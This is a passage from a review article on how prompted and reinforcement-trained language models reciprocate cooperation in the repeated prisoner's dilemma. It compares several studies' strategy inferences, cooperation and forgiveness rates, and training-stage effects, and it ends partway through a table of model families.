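# Reciprocity in prompted and in reinforcement-trained language-model agents

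## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how reciprocity is measured

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Biologists and economists study it mainly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet many times and each decides, at every meeting, whether to give up some of its own payoff to help the other or to take advantage. Researchers now have language models play the game. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested three OpenAI models in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, and Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The interest is partly practical, because companies have begun to let such models buy goods and negotiate on people's behalf, and the other party may also be a model.

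A language model's tendency to return cooperation can have two origins. It may come from the text and feedback used to train the model for general use, so that a written description of the game is enough to bring it out. A model that plays from such a description, without being trained specifically on these games, is a *prompted agent*. The tendency may instead come from further training on rewards from a repeated game, which makes the model a *game-trained agent*. The question is which origin produces conditional cooperation that is consistent across settings, survives mistakes and is hard to exploit.

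### The game

Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Four payoffs define the game: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game requires only that T > R > P > S. Most studies use 5, 3, 1 and 0, respectively.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
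|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | agent 3, partner 3 | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | agent 1, partner 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Researchers usually add the condition that 2R exceeds T + S (here 6 against 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

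Cooperation can be the better choice when another round is likely enough. Let δ be the probability of another round, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects, then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. The threshold is higher if the partner is more forgiving and just copies the agent's last move. The agent could then alternate between defecting and cooperating, and would score 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only when δ is 2/3 or more.

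If both players know which round is the last, they have no strategic reason to cooperate in any round. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Since they will defect in the final round regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this argument, called backward induction, and adds that people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. This matters for interpreting experiments on language models, many of which announce the length. Affonso's prompts state that the game has ten rounds. By contrast, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, told their models that another round would follow with 99% probability, and recorded 200 rounds without announcing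 the end.

### Strategies as five numbers

A strategy can depend on the whole history of play, but much of the theory is limited to memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating fully describe such a strategy, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move first, so CD means the agent cooperated and its partner defected.

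The last column of the table below shows what a partner earns per round if it defects every time in a long match without errors. A partner that always cooperated would earn 3 per round against every strategy in the table except always defect.

| Strategy | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD | Partner's average from constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
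| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q | 1 + 4q |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, but cooperates after a defection with probability q. Grim trigger is the unforgiving partner in the earlier example. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a high payoff (T or R) and changes it after a low one. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) named and studied Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then cooperates again even if the partner has kept defecting. Players in that study moved in turns. The five numbers in the table apply the same idea to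 the simultaneous game that most language-model studies use.

How generous can tit-for-tat afford to be? Constant defection earns the partner 1 + 4q, which stays at or below 3 as long as q is no more than 1/2. A cleverer partner alternates. It defects for 5, then cooperates and is forgiven with probability q, for an expected 3q. The two rounds together pay 5 + 3q, against 6 for steady cooperation, so this trick yields nothing only if q is 1/3 or less. The stricter limit applies, and it agrees with the general formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). (The entry prints 25% for these payoffs, which does not follow from its own formula.)

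### A match worked by hand

Let tit-for-tat play six rounds against a partner that defects once, in round two, and otherwise cooperates.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | D | C | C | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat's move | C | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Partner's points | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Tit-for-tat's points | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 17 |

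In round two, tit-for-tat cooperates and its partner defects, which is CD from tit-for-tat's side. Its probability of cooperating after CD is 0, so it defects in round three while the partner cooperates. That outcome is DC, after which its probability of cooperating is 1, so cooperation resumes in round four. The partner scores 17 over the six rounds, one point less than the 18 it would have scored if both had cooperated throughout.

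Grim trigger, playing in the same position, defects from round three to the end and scores 23 points, while its partner scores 8. The partner would have scored 20 against always cooperate.

Win-stay, lose-shift makes the same six moves here as grim trigger, because defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 5 and the strategy repeats moves that earn high payoffs. Forgiver makes the same moves as tit-for-tat. The partner would have to defect a second time, in round three, to distinguish the strategies in each pair. Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver would then cooperate in round four, while grim trigger and tit-for-tat would defect.

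### What the measures capture

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates. In the match above, tit-for-tat's cooperation rate is five in six. Studies often report this rate as their main result, and *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) calls it the study's "most important and interesting metric".

Two conditional rates come closer to measuring reciprocity. The reciprocation rate is how often an agent cooperates right after its partner cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates right after its partner defected. Affonso uses both. In the worked match, tit-for-tat's reciprocation rate is four out of four and its forgiveness rate is zero out of one. The two rates are equal for an agent that ignores its partner, so the gap between them roughly measures how much an agent's cooperation depends on its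 partner's last move.

Grim trigger also has a forgiveness rate of zero in that match, although tit-for-tat was cooperating again one round later and grim trigger never did. The difference appears in the reciprocation rate, where grim trigger scores one out of four because it keeps defecting after its partner returns to cooperation. Each rate pools two of the five numbers. Reciprocation averages the responses to CC and DC, weighted by how often each outcome occurred, and forgiveness does the same with CD and DD. If the partners in an experiment rarely return to cooperation after defecting, DC hardly occurs, and even grim trigger can have a high reciprocation rate. A high reciprocation rate with a forgiveness rate near zero therefore fits tit-for-tat as well as grim trigger.

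An agent that only repeats its own last move can also appear to reciprocate perfectly, if it started by cooperating and its partner cooperates too. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that in five commercial models the agent's own previous move generally weighed more in its next choice than the partner's did.

Exploitability is how much more a partner can earn from an agent by defecting than by cooperating throughout. A partner gains 2 points a round by defecting against always cooperate, but nothing in a long match against tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Constant defection against win-stay, lose-shift or Forgiver earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as cooperating at these payoffs. Because the 5 comes first, defecting earns more on average if there is any chance that the match will stop after each round.

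Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, apply a closely related test. They ask whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. Forgiver passes when the game is endless but fails when the game has a stopping probability. The two definitions agree for agents that cooperate fully with their own copies. They disagree about always defect, which passes Pal and colleagues' test even though a partner gains a point a round by defecting against it rather than cooperating. It would be odd to call this exploitation, since the partner is protecting itself.

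The last element is noise, meaning errors that flip a chosen action or make a partner's action look like the other one. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, model the first kind of error by giving each player a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what it intended. This changes every number p in a strategy to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε at 1%, tit-for-tat's ones become 0.99 and its zeros become 0.01. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in their last number, but when each plays its own copy, one error leads to lasting defection under grim trigger, while win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation.

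### Three standards, and why a high cooperation rate meets none of them

*Consistency* means that an agent follows the same rule whenever the game is the same. Han and colleagues tested this by multiplying all the payoffs by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change any best reply or equilibrium, so an agent that tries only to maximize its stated payoffs has no reason to play differently. A consistent agent can still adapt when the game itself changes. If the next round becomes less likely, or cooperating means giving up more payoff, theory predicts less tolerance of defection, and an agent that ignores such changes has arguably missed something about the game.

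*Tolerance of mistakes* means that cooperation soon returns after an accidental defection. *Resistance to exploitation* means that exploitability is zero or close to it. The two goals conflict. Always cooperate tolerates every mistake, but anyone can exploit it. Grim trigger cannot be exploited over a long match, but one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. The limit of 1/3 on generous tit-for-tat is one exact expression of this trade-off. Always defect is consistent and gives a defector nothing to gain over mutual defection, so these standards are worth applying only to agents that cooperate with cooperators.

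If an agent and its partner both cooperated in every round, the agent could be following any strategy in the table except always defect. The record doesn't show how the agent would respond to a mistake or an attempt to exploit it, and a test with one wording and one set of payoffs is no evidence about other wordings. Pal and colleagues paired five models in all fifteen combinations and told them that the game would last at least ten rounds. Every match ended in full cooperation, although separate questioning had shown that the models had different rules for responding to defection. Han and colleagues compared ten-round records with four standard strategies and found that several strategies often prescribed identical moves. Their matching procedure therefore returns a set of candidates, and they claim only resemblance to a strategy.

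A middling cooperation rate is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of prisoner's dilemma rounds in Affonso's experiments. Pooled over his cooperation games, its cooperation rate was 92.8% after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. An agent with those two rates would cooperate more than 90% of the time with steady cooperators and around 5% of the time with steady defectors, so its overall rate depends largely on its opponents. Self-play, in which copies of one model play each other, has a related problem. Liu and colleagues point out that swapping in a different model replaces the agent and its partners at the same time.

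### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in and produces text, so the experimenter has to put the game into words. Akata and colleagues did this in a way that many later studies follow. Their prompt stated the payoff table as written rules, gave the history of play so far, and asked for the next choice. The model answered with a single token (a word or part of one), which their program read as a move. After both players had answered, the program added the moves and scores to the history and sent the longer text back for the next round. The model's weights don't change during such a match, so the agent's only memory of its partner is the history in the prompt.

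Small choices in this set-up can affect play. Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might trigger patterns the model had learned from texts about the game. Affonso drew the letters at random from six pairs and shuffled the order of the options. Han and colleagues kept a story about a criminal interrogation, in which the players minimise penalties, and let the models reply in free text. If the program could not interpret a reply after three attempts, it recorded a defection, so failures could only lower the measured cooperation. Liu and colleagues asked for a written rationale before the move.

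Pal and colleagues elicited strategies without running matches. They described one situation, for instance that in the previous round the model had chosen L and the other agent R, asked for a one-letter answer, and repeated the question 50 times. Doing this for the opening round and the four outcomes gives the five numbers directly, including responses to situations that never arise when both players keep cooperating. The method is somewhat artificial because the model may have to respond to a defection of its own that it would never have chosen, and it sees only one past round, while an agent in an actual match would usually see them all.

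### Training stages, and learning from reward

Developers build a language model in stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. Everything afterwards is *post-training*. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Next comes preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, either through a learned reward (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or directly from the comparisons (direct preference optimization, DPO). Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues could compare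 these stages because some developers publish the intermediate versions. One of their seven model families runs from the base model Llama-3.1 through Tülu-3-SFT to Tülu-3-DPO.

When researchers compare "pretrained" agents with agents trained on a game, the pretrained ones are usually chat models that have already had a great deal of post-training, such as GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Any reciprocity these models show could come from human writing about fairness and game theory, from demonstrations of helpful behaviour, from preference training, or from some mixture, and researchers cannot tell which from the finished model's behaviour.

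Most studies in this literature train models on games using policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each move given the history in the prompt. The model plays a batch of matches, drawing its moves from those probabilities. The training program then totals the reward that followed each move and subtracts a baseline, typically an average. It adjusts the weights to make moves with above-baseline totals more probable and the others less probable. The weights shift along the average of (G − b) ∇ log π(a | h), where π(a | h) is the probability of move a after history h, G is the reward from that move onwards, and b is the baseline.

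That formula has no term for reciprocity, so what the agent learns depends on what G counts and who the partner is. Suppose an agent in training faces tit-for-tat, and both have just cooperated. If G covers only the current round, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3, so training pushes the agent towards defection. If G also covers the next round, cooperating now is better. Defecting now makes tit-for-tat retaliate in the next round, for a total of 5 if the agent then cooperates or 6 if it defects again. Cooperating now gives totals of 6 or 8 for the same next moves. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting scores 2 points more in every round, so the agent would learn to exploit that partner however many rounds G covers.

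## How prompted language models respond to cooperation and defection

The results of two early studies seem to conflict on whether prompted agents forgive defection. GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tolerated many. Later studies with more models have found both kinds of behaviour, as well as several others.

### An unforgiving GPT-4 and two lenient models

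Akata and colleagues told their players that each match would last ten rounds, and set the payoffs T, R, P and S at 10, 8, 5 and 0. In the version published in 2025, GPT-4 played against two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2, Llama 2, a copy of itself and three scripted partners. One script, which defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine, tests whether an agent will start cooperating with it.

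Against a script that defects in round one and cooperates afterwards, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and defected in the other nine. It cooperated in every round with its own copy and with a script that always cooperates, so its moves fit grim trigger. GPT-4 scored 90 points against the script that defects once, which scored 10. Tit-for-tat would have retaliated once, and both would have scored 74. Text-davinci-003 defected only once against that script and scored 74, but it defected in nine of ten rounds against the script that always cooperates, where tit-for-tat would never defect.

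The researchers changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and lengthened the game. GPT-4 remained reluctant to forgive in nearly every version. To check whether it had missed the script's return to cooperation, they told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best reply to a partner that will cooperate regardless. It returned to cooperation when told in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes.

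In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran much longer matches, of 100 rounds each, with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and repeated every condition 100 times. The partner cooperated with a fixed probability in each condition, ranging from 0 to 1. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play, and revised the prompt until the models answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

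Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do in such games, and were especially slow to retaliate when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3, by contrast, cooperated little unless the partner always cooperated. According to a summary by Pal and colleagues, when the prompt contained the full history of the match, Llama 2 began cooperating steadily after about round 50 with a partner that had defected every time.

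A random partner doesn't react to the agent's moves, so cooperating never makes it more likely to cooperate, and defecting scores higher in every round. The experiment therefore measures how lenient a model is, but it can't show whether leniency would score better with a partner that responds.

Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from differences between models. Llama 2, which was tested in both, was lenient in both. In Akata and colleagues' ten-round matches, it never defected, even against a script that always defected and left it with zero points.

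### Five strategies inferred from separate questions

Pal and colleagues asked five newer models separate questions that used the standard payoffs but avoided the game's usual vocabulary. The table gives the share of the 50 answers to each question that were cooperative, and the last column is calculated from those shares. Against a constant defector, an agent that cooperates with probability x after CD and y after DD will in the long run cooperate in y/(1 − x + y) of rounds, and each of those rounds gives the defector 4 extra points.

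| Model | Opening | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD | Closest strategy | Partner's average from constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Forgiver | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Grim trigger | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | 3.00 |
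| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat | 2.72 |

Every model continued mutual cooperation in all 50 answers, and all but Llama 3.3 defected every time after a partner had exploited them. The models differed mainly in whether they returned to cooperation after defecting themselves. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 always tried cooperating again, and GPT-4o never did. After exploiting a cooperator, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 went back to cooperating, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o kept defecting. GPT-5's answers in that case were split 27 to 23.

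In an endless game, constant defection earns no more against any of the five strategies than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation pays, and all five are Nash equilibria. When the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 remain equilibria. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy fails only narrowly. Constant defection earns 3.01 points a round against it instead of 3, and about 2% of a million randomly generated memory-one strategies do better against it than a copy of itself does.

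When the prompt described a game with only one round, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 8 of 50 answers. Most of these models' cooperation evidently depends on having later rounds, as reciprocity requires. Llama 3.3 cooperated in all 50 answers, so at least some of its cooperation does not depend on getting anything in return.

Adding a second past round to the question changed some of the models' rules. Claude Sonnet 4 still answered a defection with a defection and resumed cooperation once the partner had. But if the partner defected again, it now defected for a second round before trying cooperation. By these answers, it would cooperate with a constant defector in one round out of three instead of one out of two, which lowers the defector's average payoff from 3 to 2.33. Llama 3.3 became easier to exploit. It would settle into cooperating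 with a constant defector in two rounds out of three, giving the defector an average of 3.67. A strategy inferred from one past round can therefore fail to predict what the same model does with a longer history.

### How the strategies fare in tournaments

Pal and colleagues calculated how the five inferred strategies would score against one another and against copies of themselves, with a 1% chance of the game ending after each round. Full cooperation in all five pairings would give a strategy a score of 15. GPT-5's strategy scored highest (14.9793), followed by those of Claude Sonnet 4 (14.9792), Llama 3.3 (14.9675), GPT-4o (14.8476) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (14.5512).

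The researchers repeated the calculation with strategies elicited under other payoffs, stopping probabilities and wordings, for 15 sets in all. Claude Sonnet 4 won 12 of these tournaments, and 11 when they left out matches between copies. It finished in the top three every time, and they conclude that Forgiver does well among language models.

This success can be narrow, because the baseline tournament rewards recovery from a single opening defection. Four of the five strategies always open with cooperation and keep cooperating with each other, so any two of them earn exactly 3 points a round. All the differences in score come from the 18% of matches that Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with a defection. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperates again after mutual defection, so it and Gemini soon return to cooperation. GPT-4o never cooperates again after mutual defection, and it exploits Gemini's repeated attempts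 to restore cooperation, averaging 2.85 points in their matches to Gemini's 2.59. The tournament includes no strategy designed to exploit the others, so it can't show how Forgiver would do against one.

In *Strategic intelligence in large language models* (2025), which Pal and colleagues summarise, Payne and Alloui-Cros used a more varied field of two language-model agents and ten scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, random play and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. After each round-robin, participants reproduced in proportion to their average payoff, and their offspring played the next round-robin. The models saw up to 20 rounds of history. Claude 3 Haiku reciprocated but was forgiving, Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini were relatively cooperative.

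The Gemini result fits the answers to the separate questions fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in only 1 of 50 answers after exploiting a cooperator, so it would keep exploiting any partner that didn't retaliate. But it rarely defects first, so a partner that always cooperates would usually not encounter this behavior.

### Twenty-five models in ten-round matches

In actual matches, the 25 models Affonso tested had overall cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed far less in coordination games and in tests of strategic reasoning, so the spread in cooperation does not seem to come from some models understanding games better.

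These rates are averages over ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, and the others include public goods games and a game in which a shared resource collapses if players take too much. One of Affonso's figures mislabels the 1.5% and the 71.5% as prisoner's dilemma rates. The table shows about half of the models.

| Model | Cooperation | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Affonso's type | Partners |
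|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator | Scripts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | Strict reciprocator | Scripts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator | Scripts and models |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder | Scripts and models |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder | Scripts |
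| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | Unconditional defector | Scripts and models |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator | Scripts |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator | Scripts |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator | Scripts and models |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector | Scripts and models |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator | Scripts and models |
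| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator | Scripts and models |

The differences in the last column make the results harder to compare. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials of each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models, their developers' more capable and expensive ones, played only the scripted strategies, with a single trial each. So only the first group played against GPT-5 Nano and other habitual defectors.

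Claude Haiku 4.5's partner had just defected in half of the rounds used to calculate its conditional cooperation rates, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. Based on those rates, Haiku should cooperate about 37% of the time after round one and Opus 68%. If Haiku had seen as few defections as Opus, its expected rate would be 51%. By this rough estimate, the difference in how often their partners defected explains a little under half of the gap between the two models. The models' own behavior caused some of that difference, though, since a partner such as tit-for-tat cooperates more with an agent that cooperates.

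### Whether the behavioural types hold up

Affonso calls a model a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A grudge-holder meets both conditions and forgives less than 3% of the time. The Claude models are strict reciprocators that forgive roughly 4% to 9% of the time, and the Gemini 3 models are grudge-holders. Affonso compares strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger.

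For the frontier models, the evidence for this distinction is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro about 5 of 181. The 95% intervals are about 2% to 9% for Opus and 1% to 6% for Gemini, and these are probably too narrow because they treat rounds of the same match as independent. GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5% of defections, which makes it a grudge-holder by Affonso's threshold, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each faced around 2,000 defections, enough to show a reliable difference, but one almost never forgave and the other forgave only one time in twenty.

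Affonso suggests that forgiving 4% to 9% of the time keeps a single defection from locking two players into mutual defection. That seems optimistic for a ten-round match. At 4.5%, an agent forgives about one defection in 22, so most matches would end before it forgave any.

A forgiveness rate near zero fits tit-for-tat as well as it fits grim trigger. Only the reciprocation rate could show whether a model keeps defecting after its opponent returns to cooperation, but Gemini 3 Pro's rate includes the final round, where the model always defects. Against an opponent that always cooperates, cooperating in every round from two to nine would still give it a reciprocation rate of only eight out of nine, or 89%. Its actual rate of 77.5% could reflect some continued defection of this kind, but Affonso's pooled rates don't establish that.

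The other types are easier to defend. GPT-5 Nano nearly always defected, whatever its partner had done. GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 clearly responded to defection but still forgave it about a fifth of the time. That rate is below the one-third limit for generous tit-for-tat at the standard payoffs, but neither model reliably repaid cooperation, which generous tit-for-tat would do.

### The last round

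The prompts announced the number of rounds, so Affonso could see what the models did in the last round, when no retaliation could follow. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of cases in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%. In experiments with people, final-round cooperation usually lies between 10% and 20%.

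Affonso interprets the Claude pattern as cooperation for its own sake, and notes that these models' written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even at the end. The Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until round nine, then about strategy and defection. Affonso concedes that the Claude models may instead not apply backward induction to this kind of choice. The 56.9% also averages over friendly and hostile scripts, so an agent that kept reciprocating in round ten as it had in round nine would produce much the same number.

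Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the account well, since its cooperation dropped from 60.9% to 32.2%. Models other than Claude also cooperate in the last round. When Pal and colleagues ran matches of exactly ten rounds among their five models, only GPT-5 defected in the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated to the end, unlike the later Gemini 3 Pro.

Cooperating in the last round makes an agent slightly exploitable in any game of known length. At the standard payoffs, a partner that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 2 points more than if it had cooperated throughout. An agent that plays like Gemini 3 Pro defects this way against a steady cooperator, which cannot predict the defection from the agent's high cooperation rate in earlier rounds.

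### Change between model generations

A developer's new model may not behave like its previous one. In Affonso's data, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. All six models faced the same range of partners, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

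The larger models show no such steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of cases, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7%. Affonso writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but by the paper's own rates defection less than doubles, from about 50% of moves to 94%. Even so, a company that tested its purchasing agent for reciprocity would have to test it again after every upgrade.

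Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models, since developer identity predicted cooperation better than size or reasoning ability did.

### Why the studies describe the same models differently

In the separate questions that Pal and colleagues asked, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual defection (DD). In Affonso's matches, the Claude models cooperated less than 10% of the time after a partner's defection. The results differ partly because Affonso's forgiveness rate combines DD with CD, where the model cooperated and its partner defected. The Forgiver strategy cooperates after DD but defects after CD. If Affonso had reported CD alone, the studies would agree well, because the 0 forgiving answers out of 50 that Pal and colleagues found after CD are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

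However, pooling can't explain the whole gap. One of Affonso's scripts always defects, and Forgiver would cooperate with it every other round, giving a forgiveness rate near 50%. Even the less tolerant rule that Claude Sonnet 4 followed when it saw two past rounds would give about 33%. The models in the matches must have behaved differently after mutual defection.

The two studies also tested different models, since the oldest Claude models in Affonso's study belong to version 4.5. Affonso's prompts showed every round played so far and announced that the match would last ten rounds, which gives a strategic agent less reason to repair cooperation as the end approaches. Pal and colleagues mentioned only "several rounds" and told the models to answer with just a letter, while Affonso let them write out their reasoning. Pal and colleagues also used sampling settings that make output nearly deterministic,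 while Affonso used one that lets answers vary. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently in the two studies, even though both used the same version. It was among the most forgiving of the five models that Pal and colleagues questioned, and it always continued mutual cooperation. In Affonso's matches it cooperated 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection, so a partner would have received slightly more cooperation by defecting. One possible reason, suggested by Affonso's supplement, is that the letter that stood for cooperation could change from one round to the next. A model that copied letters from the history without working out their current meaning would have replied almost at random to its partner's moves.

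## How each stage of training changes a model's reciprocity

Affonso attributes the difference to developers' training methods but doesn't identify which part of the training matters. In *CoopShift*, released in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested three versions from each of seven model families: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and a later version after preference or reward training. They were looking for the memory curse, a drop in cooperation when the prompt shows more past rounds, which Liu, Li and colleagues named in *The Memory Curse* (2026).

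### Twenty-one versions of seven models

The 21 checkpoints, or saved versions, have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds in seven games, with 84 payoff settings in all. The prompt showed either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

Six of the games offer one cooperative and one uncooperative option. In the public goods game, players keep a unit or put it into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. In the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma for three, players can each give up some of their own payoff to benefit both others. The seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, instead has two players each claim a sum of money. The lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense, so high claims are cooperative.

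The table gives the change in cooperation when the prompt showed 40 rounds instead of 2, averaged over the six two-option games. The intervals treat the seven families as a sample.

| Stage | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval | Families that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 | −4.8 to +2.5 | 2 of 7 |
| After demonstrations | −8.1 | −13.2 to −3.1 | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 | −16.8 to −5.0 | 7 of 7 |

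The declines at both later stages are clearly different from zero, but the comparison between stages is less certain. Models trained on demonstrations lost 6.9 points more than their base models, though the interval (−13.7 to −0.2) only just excludes zero. After the final stage, preference or reward training, models lost 9.8 points more than base (−16.7 to −2.9). The step from demonstrations to this final stage added 2.8 points to the loss, with an interval that includes zero (−6.9 to +1.2). Most of the change had already appeared by the demonstration stage, and any further effect of the last stage could be chance.

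### Base models that cooperate whatever happens

The averages combine families that behaved very differently. The next table shows each family's cooperation in the donation game with 40 rounds visible, averaged over the game's payoffs, and its history effect across the six games.

| Family | Donation game: base | after demonstrations | final stage | History effect: base | after demonstrations | final stage |
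|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 10% | 5% | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 89% | 14% | 6% | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% | 27% | 15% | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
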